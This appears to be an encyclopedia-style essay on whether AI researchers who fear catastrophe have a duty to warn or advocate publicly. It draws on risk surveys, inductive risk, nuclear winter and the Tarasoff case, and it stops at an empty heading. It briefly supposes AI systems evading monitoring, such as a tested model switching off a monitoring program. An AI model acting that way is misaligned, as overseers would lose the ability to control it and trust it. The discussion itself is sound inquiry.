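# Whether researchers who believe catastrophe is likely have a duty to advocate publicly

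## The question and the ideas it rests on

Scientists sometimes come to believe that their own field may cause a catastrophe, or that its findings point to one. Nuclear physicists came to believe this once they had built the atomic bomb, atmospheric chemists when they worked out in the 1970s that common refrigerants could destroy the ozone layer, and climate scientists as the evidence of global warming grew. Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now believe it about the systems they and their colleagues build. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of very many deaths, up to human extinction. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry that people could use extremely powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make biological agents, or could lose control of it. The worry reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a researcher resigned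 from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and colleagues who still worked there agreed with it.

Researchers who believe catastrophe is likely must decide whether they have a duty to say so publicly, and whether they also have a duty to campaign for a remedy. Writers on the subject often merge these two questions. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, for example, raises the question of whether scientists who fear for society are "morally obligated to promote policy actions" that they see as a logical extension of their findings. This wording leaves out the simpler act of telling people about the danger. It also leaves open whether a policy can be a logical extension of a finding.

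### What "duty" can mean

People who argue over whether a researcher has a duty to speak may have different claims in mind. One is that the researcher may speak, because no norm of science, contract or law makes it wrong. Another is that speaking deserves praise, but nobody could fairly blame the researcher for staying silent. A stronger claim is that the researcher may stay silent only if the silence does not mislead anyone. The strongest is that the researcher must speak, and that silence is itself wrong.

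Philosophers call acts that go beyond the call of duty "supererogatory". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), J. O. Urmson opened the modern discussion in 1958 by attacking the practice of classifying every act as obligatory, permitted or prohibited. A person who falls on a live grenade to save others does something far better than a merely permitted act, yet nobody could have demanded it. Many definitions of supererogation include great sacrifice or risk to the person who acts, though philosophers dispute whether sacrifice is essential. If it does matter, the same statement to a reporter could be heroic for an employee who will lose their job over it but fairly ordinary for a tenured professor.

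The encyclopedia also describes a middle category, which it credits to the philosophers Horgan and Timmons. It consists of acts that others can morally expect of a person even though no duty requires them, such as thanking someone for a gift. Omitting such an act does attract blame. Some of the disappointment people feel toward a silent expert may be of this kind.

All these distinctions are harder to maintain when the danger is very large. If billions of lives are at stake, a lost job or a damaged reputation seems minor, and it is hard to see how warning the public could be admirable but not required. But if high enough stakes turned every good act into a duty, people who believed catastrophe was likely would have no room for a life of their own, and the duty would apply equally to those who were mistaken.

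The claim about misleading silence depends less on the stakes. In a discussion of science and advocacy, the RSPB, the British bird conservation charity, says scientists may worry that "a failure to speak up might give the impression that all was well". Whether silence gives that impression depends on who is silent. Swimmers will take a calm lifeguard, but not a calm sunbather, as a sign that the water is safe. A researcher who the public believes is watching for danger is in the lifeguard's position. Such a person can often avoid misleading people without issuing a public warning, for instance by refusing to sign a reassuring statement or by correcting a colleague's.

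### Warning and advocacy

Warning means telling people that a harm may come, how likely one thinks it is, and why. For example, a researcher might warn, "I think there is about a 10 percent chance that AI will kill most people within ten years, because companies are building systems they do not know how to control." Advocacy means publicly urging a particular policy or course of action. A researcher might advocate by saying, "Governments should ban the training of any system more capable than today's until someone can show how to control it."

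Anyone who disputes the warning has to argue about how capable AI systems will become and how well people will control them. But a critic of the ban can accept the warning and still object that other countries would ignore the ban, that no state could enforce it, or that it would delay medical discoveries on which living patients depend. To answer these objections, the researcher would need to know about diplomacy and law, and to judge how much present benefit people should give up for future safety. Training in machine learning gives the researcher no special authority on either point. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made the same distinction, urging scientists to tell their audiences that "what to do" is a value choice, while "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific issues.

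People who agree on the odds of catastrophe can therefore want opposite things. Of two researchers who put the chance at 10 percent, one may want every company to stop, while the other may want the most careful company to race ahead of careless rivals. Some present and former Anthropic staff explain the company's conduct in the second way, in accounts reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

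Climate scientists have long had to think about where informing the public ends and advocacy begins. In *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed 47 of them. Some feared that advocacy would compromise their impartiality and invite charges of bias. Some nevertheless regarded informing and warning the public as their duty. So working scientists recognize this distinction, whatever its philosophical standing.

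Audiences are less patient with a warning that offers no remedy. The journalist Forlini (2026) complained that the September resignation post left out the most essential matter, what people are supposed to do about the danger. The complaint has some weight, since such a warning can leave readers frightened and idle. But the warning is still useful, just as a neighbor who smells gas helps by reporting it, even without knowing how to fix the pipe.

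The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2015) raised a deeper objection in *What should climate scientists advocate for?*, arguing that in a politicized field every public statement is inevitably advocacy for some position, view or outcome. This is plausible as a description of motives and effects, since few people would announce a 10 percent chance of mass death on television without hoping that somebody will act. But Schmidt's sense of advocacy is much wider than urging a particular policy, and a person can urge others to take a risk seriously while leaving the choice of policy open. Schmidt himself advises scientists to be explicit about the mix of values and science behind their views, which they can do only if they can tell the two apart. Some statements will still be hard to classify, such as the one-sentence statement of 2023 whose signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction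 from AI should be a global priority but named no policy.

### How likely "likely" is

In ordinary English, a likely event is one that will probably happen. Most of the prominent researchers who warn about AI do not think catastrophe is likely in that sense. Their credences, meaning how probable they take a claim to be, tend to be nearer 10 percent than 50. Axios lists 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. At the extremes, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers such a catastrophe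 much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

These figures refer to different events. Some people mean literal extinction, others mean the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control, and many give no date. Hinton has said that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Surveys of larger groups produce lower or more conditional figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers gives a 2023 median of 5 percent for extinction or something similar, and 10 percent for one wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined catastrophe more precisely, as an event due to AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In May and June 2026, the median expert on its AI panel gave a probability of 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by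 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figures rise to 1, 5 and 10 percent.

A researcher who believes there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years is therefore well above the middle of that panel, even on its rapid scenario. That researcher also believes there is a 90 percent chance that the decade will pass without catastrophe, and so should expect that a public warning will probably look like a false alarm.

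A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is still large. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about 1 percent a year. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of the world's roughly 8 billion people, a 10 percent chance of it would amount to 80 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by the probability). Axios points out that people inside a lab can use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

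But this multiplication can't establish a duty on its own, because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can get an alarming number from a tiny probability. Even the panel's lowest figure, 0.08 percent, yields 640,000 expected deaths by the same arithmetic. Whether researchers have a duty must also depend partly on how well supported the probability is.

### Four bodies of thought

Moral philosophers, courts and professional bodies have tried to settle when a person who knows of a danger must warn those at risk, or those able to protect them. The clearest cases involve an identifiable victim and a special relationship, as when a psychotherapist's patient threatens to kill a particular person. The situation of an AI researcher who thinks that everyone alive faces a one-in-ten risk is very different, and whether that researcher has a duty to advocate publicly depends largely on how far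 the reasoning from the clearer cases applies.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, counted disinterestedness among the norms of science. He meant that the institution of science controls whatever motives scientists have, including selfish ones, chiefly because expert colleagues check one another's results. This control weakens when scientists deal directly with lay people, as they do when they issue a public warning, because lay people often cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one.

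In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, Max Weber distinguished stating facts from answering how people should act, and held that a teacher must not press political views on students who have to sit and listen. Scholars call this demand value freedom. It leaves academics free to speak about politics elsewhere, and Weber said that taking a clear stand at a political meeting is "one's damned duty".

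Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, sorts experts by what they do with their knowledge in public life. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no part in their use, a science arbiter answers factual questions for decision makers, an issue advocate argues for a particular policy, and an honest broker sets out or widens the range of choices. A person in any public role may feel the "double ethical bind" that Schneider described in a 1989 interview: scientists owe their audience every doubt and caveat, but as human beings they also want to reduce the danger, and that takes media coverage, which favors simple and dramatic statements.

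### Three invented researchers

Suppose three researchers have studied the same published evidence, and each thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. Since they agree on the risk, any difference in what they ought to do must come from their positions: what else they know, who relies on them, what they have promised, and what they stand to gain or lose.

The professor teaches machine learning at a university, has tenure, owns no shares in AI companies and has signed no confidentiality agreement. Someone in this position risks little by speaking publicly. But other specialists could find everything the professor knows about AI in print, and several thousand people could give the same warning. If there is a duty, it is unclear why it should fall on this professor in particular. The professor also has students, who came to learn machine learning and who depend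 on the professor for their grades.

The company researcher works on safety at a leading AI company and holds its shares. This person sees models and test results before the public does, which makes a warning more informative but also harder to give without breaking a promise of confidentiality. The shares can be worth a lot of money. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI reportedly at more than $1 trillion. A warning might frighten investors, or it might persuade them that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful, and outsiders cannot easily tell which effect the researcher intended. Unlike the professor, the company researcher can argue with the people who decide what the company builds. And because the job is safety, outsiders may take this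 person's silence as a sign that the work is going well.

The assessor is a scientist who helps write an official assessment of AI risks for governments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote one such assessment, the second *International AI Safety Report*, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations. They wrote it on the understanding that it "does not make specific policy recommendations". The United Nations (2025) has also set up a 40-member scientific panel whose annual summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The assessor's job is to describe danger, and advocacy in the assessment would break the terms on which governments agreed to read it.

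Those terms still allow an assessor to say a good deal. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They do not choose between the two. But the terms leave no place for the assessor's own estimate of 10 percent. An assessment of this kind gives a joint reading of the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues include a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it. An assessor may therefore sign a chapter that is accurate in every sentence but expresses much less concern than they feel.

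## Is the evidence strong enough to warn the public?

A researcher may believe there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still wonder whether the grounds for that belief are good enough to put before the public. Scientists normally hold a claim back until the evidence for it is strong. If they do this when the claim is about a catastrophe, they face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe.

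### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic account of this problem in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles contains no duds. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had to be that setting off the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

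If a researcher stays silent about a real danger, people may die when a warning would have saved them. A false alarm, however, frightens people, diverts money and effort, and makes the next warning less credible. Philosophers call the chance of making either mistake, together with the harm it would do, inductive risk. If silence would be a much worse mistake than a false alarm, the researcher should speak on weaker evidence than a journal would require.

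Rudner's argument also explains how people can agree on the odds but disagree about what to do. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked national security professionals to compare how likely they thought an AI-induced catastrophe was with the threshold of risk they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent put the probability at or above their own threshold. Some may have thought the probability was high, while others may have set a low threshold.

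The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey thought that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who must act weigh that probability against what they stand to lose. One buyer may want a batch of polio vaccine for children and another for animals, and no single standard of proof suits both. This division of labor appeals to many scientists, and the assessor who writes reports for governments works under something close to it. A researcher who followed Jeffrey would only announce and explain the 10 percent figure.

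Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who reports a probability of 10 percent has accepted the claim that the figure is 10 percent and not 1 or 30. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a hypothesis about what that degree is. Even if Jeffrey was right, announcing the figure on television is still an act, and the researcher has to weigh its consequences like those of any other act.

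The philosopher of science Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists risk harmful errors long before they have a probability to report. In research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as cancer will seldom miss a real danger but will raise more false alarms, while one who leaves them out does the reverse. Either policy shapes the probability they finally report. AI testers face the same choice when a model switches off a monitoring program during a test and nobody can tell whether it did so to evade oversight or by mistake.

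In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may help to settle how much evidence is enough, but may never take the place of evidence. So a researcher may warn the public on weaker evidence than they would want for a paper, explaining that they are doing so because many lives are at stake, but may not raise an estimate from 2 percent to 10 percent to get more attention.

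### Multiplying the stakes

Some people try to settle the matter by arithmetic. Let *p* be the researcher's credence in the catastrophe, *q* the chance that one more voice averts it, and *L* the number of lives lost if it happens. The researcher should then speak whenever

*p* × *q* × *L* > the costs of speaking.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a researcher believes there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that speaking out would prevent it. Speaking out would then save an expected 80,000 lives, which far outweighs a lost job. If the researcher put the chance of catastrophe at only 0.1 percent, the expected number would still be 800.

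But almost everyone passes this test. If the credence stays at 10 percent and the chance of making a difference falls to one in a billion, the expected benefit is still 0.8 of a life, which most people would value more than avoiding an awkward interview. Under this rule, anyone with a slight suspicion that AI, an engineered virus or a physics experiment could cause a catastrophe ought to warn the public. If they all did, the public couldn't tell which warnings were based on good evidence and which on a hunch.

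No one knows *q* either, and it could even be negative. Some critics contend that talk of extinction advertises the power of AI, draws in investors and distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that such talk had caused the surge of investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success led to both the investment and the worry. This answers the complaint about investors, but it does not show that warnings help.

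Another problem arises when many people can each act alone. Nick Bostrom and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that the person most likely to act in such a group is the one who most overestimates the value of acting. If a thousand researchers judge separately whether the danger justifies warning the public, the first warnings will come from those who overestimate the danger. Researchers can correct for this by finding out what well-informed colleagues think, and why, before they go public.

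The formula also leaves out how a false alarm affects later warnings, unless the researcher counts that among the downsides. Suppose clear evidence of danger will arrive in five years, and a trusted community of researchers would then have a 50 percent chance of averting the harm. If one premature warning lowers that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, to 49.9 percent, the expected loss is 10 percent × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 800,000 lives, ten times what the warning gained in the first calculation. These figures are also invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the result.

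Research on tornado warnings gives some idea of the effect's size. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes kill more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings have been false. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in that share went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the American southeast and judged the fear of a complacent public overblown. The comparison is also limited because a tornado warning proves right or wrong within the hour. Since even a sound warning of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe will usually look like a false alarm in hindsight, the researcher should say from the start that there is a 90 percent chance it won't happen.

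### What AI researchers estimate

Much of the support cited for a credence of 10 percent comes from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the best known, which collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, wrote to every author it could reach, kept the topic vague in the invitation and paid people to take part, and 15 percent of those it contacted responded.

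The survey team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. A third group answered the first version with a 100-year time limit. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

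Answers varied widely around the median of 5 percent. On the first version, the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When the organizers of that event, held at Harvard, asked their audience a similar question, the mean was 50.5 percent. People who choose to attend an evening about AI and extinction are not typical, so the result mainly shows how much the answer can depend on who is asked.

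In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned the newest panel to give such probabilities. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Ezra Karger and colleagues ran an earlier contest in 2022, which lets us compare experts' and superforecasters' estimates for extinction itself.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Median |
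|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | AI experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
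| Karger and colleagues, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The second row is a reason for caution. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median answer was 10 percent among respondents asked about the narrower event and 5 percent among those asked about the broader one. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. The same survey contains an even larger discrepancy. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give even odds of full automation of human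 occupations until 2116. Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting.

Definitions matter as much as wording. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, and its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. That threshold makes the finding less alarming than it sounds beside the figures in the table. Superforecasters are no less worried than experts about harms of a similar size. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median expert said 62. Serious disagreement begins over whether harms would escalate from a large accident to mass death.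 Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything worse happened.

Critics have also attacked the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea it is supposed to measure. AI Impacts answers that half of the respondents considered everyday harms, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction. Researchers at University College London instead asked people in the field, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers suggest extinction is not the main worry. Of the 4,260 researchers in that survey, 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9 percent thought the reverse, according to Tech Brew (2025).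 But these findings are compatible with Grace and colleagues' survey, in which nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5 percent chance to something as bad as extinction.

Support for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 percent had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. The two questions differ, though, and what researchers want done is a poor guide to how likely they think catastrophe is. The 2023 figures remain the usual benchmark for their probability estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence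 at 10%* (2026) still used them as the human comparison for the answers of 241 AI models. The models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

### Whether such numbers can guide anyone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should use any of these figures to make decisions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a reliable probability needs a basis such as past cases or a tested theory. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike because they understand orbits and can count craters. AI has never caused an extinction, and no tested theory describes how it would. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which they regard as speculation expressed as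 numbers.

A good forecasting record on other questions does not make such judgments reliable. A forecaster might give a 1 percent chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters when the true chance of each is 1 in 10,000. Almost certainly, none would happen. But there would be a 37 percent chance of that even if the 1 percent estimates were right, so the record would be only weak evidence that they were a hundred times too high. Shendruk (2026), a journalist, objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a figure such as 10 percent sounds scientific and so gives authority to a claim with no data behind it.

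Defenders of numerical estimates reply that describing the risk only in words is worse. When a researcher speaks of "a real risk", one listener may take it to mean 1 percent and another 50 percent, and neither can tell whether they disagree with the researcher. A stated number also lets others hold the forecaster to account. Defenders add that if nobody can tell whether the chance is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, nobody is entitled to assure the public that it is negligible. A government that does nothing because the estimates are unreliable is in effect treating the risk as low.

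Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answer that last point by saying governments should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Kapoor has since agreed on many of those measures with the AI 2027 team, whose scenario has AI overtaking human abilities within a few years. Their agreement suggests that people can take the danger seriously without trusting any particular estimate of its probability. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) sets out their shared view that no one has yet solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. It recommends keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, requiring independent audits, and preventing AI systems from improving themselves without monitoring.

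Forecasters have often expected too little of AI. In 2023, AI researchers listed publishable mathematical theorems among the few tasks they thought AI was more than ten years from mastering. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that in October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of manuscripts to share its AI's progress in mathematics. Some people think such errors settle the dispute, but a forecast of what AI can do is different from a forecast of what will happen to people as a result. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task from 2060 to 2047, yet the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 percent to 9 percent.

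The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress up to 2030 is rapid, so evidence of rapid progress should move anyone who trusts them toward the higher estimate. But that estimate depends on the assumption that rapid progress leads to mass death, which evidence of rapid progress doesn't test.

The surveys show that a large share of the people who know the technology best put the chance of something like extinction at 10 percent or more, in answer to several versions of the question. This justifies telling the public that many informed people see a serious danger, that others think the risk is far lower, and that nobody knows how to calculate it. The professor from the previous section can say all of that today. But the surveys don't measure the risk itself, so they don't justify presenting 10 percent as a scientific result.

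### Nuclear winter

On October 30, 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan raised the possibility that nuclear war could cause human extinction in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. He and four colleagues, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, had calculated that smoke from burning cities would block most of the sunlight and freeze the land for months, even in summer. Their paper, *Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions*, came out in *Science* on December 23, almost eight weeks later.

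More than 100 scientists had examined the results before Sagan's article appeared. But the calculation was crude. The team used a one-dimensional model, which tracked how temperature changed with height but left out the winds that would spread the smoke unevenly and the oceans that would warm the land. For many wars of several thousand megatons, it predicted land temperatures of −15 to −25 °C. That winter, in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan moved from warning to advocacy. He suggested that somewhere between 500 and 2,000 strategic warheads might be enough to cause a climatic catastrophe, and urged the superpowers to cut their arsenals below that level.

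Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, repeated the simulation with a three-dimensional model. Heat from the oceans, patchy smoke and rain that washed out soot made the cooling milder and shorter. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), they concluded that the apocalyptic version of the hypothesis now had "a vanishingly low level of probability". They still thought the climatic effects could devastate harvests and so threaten people far from the war, but the public mostly remembered the first conclusion.

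Sagan's team narrowed its claims in 1990. It now expected summer temperatures over land in the northern middle latitudes to fall by an average of 10 to 20 °C after a full-scale war. Sagan then damaged the cause in January 1991, as war in the Persian Gulf began, by warning that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt the weather across much of southern Asia. The wells burned for months, but little of the smoke rose high enough to spread that far, and Sagan later acknowledged the mistake in print.

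Researchers kept testing the hypothesis after that embarrassment. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere. In the model, average global temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C, and the cooling lasted for years, much longer than the models of the 1980s had indicated. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 5 billion people could die after such a war, mostly from hunger. Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) disputed similar findings about a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, because most of the soot in its simulations never reached the upper atmosphere. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed every step of the reasoning, from the fuel in cities to the failure of crops, and found large uncertainties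 in nearly all of them.

Sagan's admirers and detractors are each partly right. Scientists still study the mechanism he described, and famine on the scale they now discuss would be a catastrophe. But the temperatures he predicted were too low, and a model without oceans gave little support to the talk of extinction. He was right to warn before the science was settled, because only a nuclear war could have provided certainty. It is harder to defend his giving the public such a stark picture weeks before other scientists could read the full paper, and harder still to defend his deriving a number of warheads from it.

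Unlike many AI warnings, his consisted of steps that other people could check: how much would burn, how much soot would rise, and how long it would stay there. Thompson and Schneider corrected it within three years because they could see which parts to replace.

### When a warning has outrun its evidence

One way to judge a researcher's warning about AI is to ask what would have to happen on the way to catastrophe, and which finding would lower their estimate of its probability. They might say the estimate would halve if several new generations of AI systems stopped trying to evade monitoring, even when they had no sign that anyone was testing them. A researcher who can name no such finding may still be right, but their warning expresses a general feeling more than a conclusion drawn from evidence.

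Another sign is an estimate repeated without its conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* lists an estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. Without that assumption, the figure reads as an unconditional prediction. The date attached to an estimate can change just as easily. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10 percent "within the next decade", and Shendruk, while criticizing the estimate, restated it a few lines later as a chance of destruction by 2030.

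Readers should also be suspicious when a researcher states a claim more firmly in public than among colleagues, or presents the worst result in a range as the expected one. The company researcher needs particular care with test results that only insiders have seen. These may be the best evidence anyone has, but outsiders can't check them and don't yet have enough reason to trust a warning based on them. A company researcher who can't disclose the results can at least say what kind of test they came from and how much of the estimate depends on them.

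The hardest sign to detect is in one's own reasoning. Researchers who fear a catastrophe may examine every reassuring result for flaws but accept alarming ones with less scrutiny, and each decision will seem prudent to them. They can apply Douglas's rule privately by asking whether they would still put their estimate at 10 percent if they learned that nobody would ever hear it.

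## Does a duty to warn fall on this researcher?

A researcher may have good enough reason to warn the public and still ask why they should be the one to do it. Thousands of other people have read the same evidence, and many of them have less to lose. Philosophers, courts and professional bodies offer five main reasons why a duty might fall on a particular person. That person may be able to prevent great harm with little sacrifice, know something that others don't, belong to a profession that requires its members to warn, be taking part in a wrong, or hold information that the people at risk have a claim to.

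### Rescue

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. He concluded that people who can prevent something very bad, without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, ought to do so. An AI catastrophe would be very bad and an interview takes an afternoon, so the principle seems to require the researcher to give the interview.

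The argument assumes that the interview would prevent something, which is doubtful. The passer-by can see that wading in will save the child, but the effect of a warning depends on what editors, voters, ministers and companies do next. Multiplying a tiny chance of success by billions of lives doesn't rescue the argument, because the same calculation would oblige almost everyone to act. The principle also doesn't identify who must help when many people could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* similarly says, of whether companies must help solve the world's problems, that many people agree someone should, and that the controversy is over who should help and how much.

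In some ordinary situations, though, the principle applies almost fully. If a legislator's adviser calls to ask whether the danger is real, a truthful answer takes ten minutes and goes to someone who can use it, so a researcher would need a good reason to refuse.

### Special knowledge

The case for a duty to warn is stronger when a researcher knows something that the people in danger cannot find out. The best-known legal case of this kind began in August 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' complaint, the psychologist asked the campus police to help get Poddar committed. Officers detained him, decided that he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her.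 The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue the therapists of Prosenjit Poddar, the man who killed her, for failing to protect her. Traditionally, a person has no general duty to warn others about what a third party may do. The court applied an exception for anyone who has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the likely victim, and held that treating a patient creates one. The campus police also knew about the threat, but the court found that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no such relationship with her or Poddar. A professor who has read the published evidence about AI is in much the same position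 as those officers, whose knowledge of the danger was not enough to create a duty.

The case for a duty in *Tarasoff* was also stronger because the victim was one identifiable person, who could have taken precautions. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court considered the case of a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighborhood without saying which one. The county released him, and he killed a boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood's parents, partly because so general a warning would have done little to protect anyone. A warning that AI may kill everyone is even more general, and listeners can't avoid the danger by taking precautions of their own. It is useful mainly to people who can change what companies build. *Tarasoff* allowed for such indirect protection, since a therapist might meet the duty by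 telling the police or others likely to alert the victim.

The ruling gives more support to a duty to warn when forecasts are uncertain. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies had argued that therapists cannot predict violence reliably and are wrong more often than right. The court answered that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that hindsight alone cannot prove them negligent. It called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. By this reasoning, a researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe isn't excused because the warning would probably be a false alarm. But a needless warning about AI could do much more harm, since it could divert a whole industry, while a needless warning to Tarasoff would have upset a patient and frightened a family.

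In a 2014 newspaper article, excerpted on the blog RealClimate, the climate scientist Michael Mann argued that scientists' knowledge gives them a duty to speak out. He borrowed the American government's advice to citizens, "If you see something, say something", and asked how history would judge scientists who watched the threat unfold but failed to convey the urgency of acting.

The slogan suits Mann's case less well than it first appears, because a traveler who notices an abandoned bag may be the only person who has seen it, while thousands of scientists had reported global warming by 2014. The slogan fits a company researcher who has seen an alarming test result much better. The traveler also has only to report the bag, and can leave the police to decide whether to close the station.

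### Professional duties

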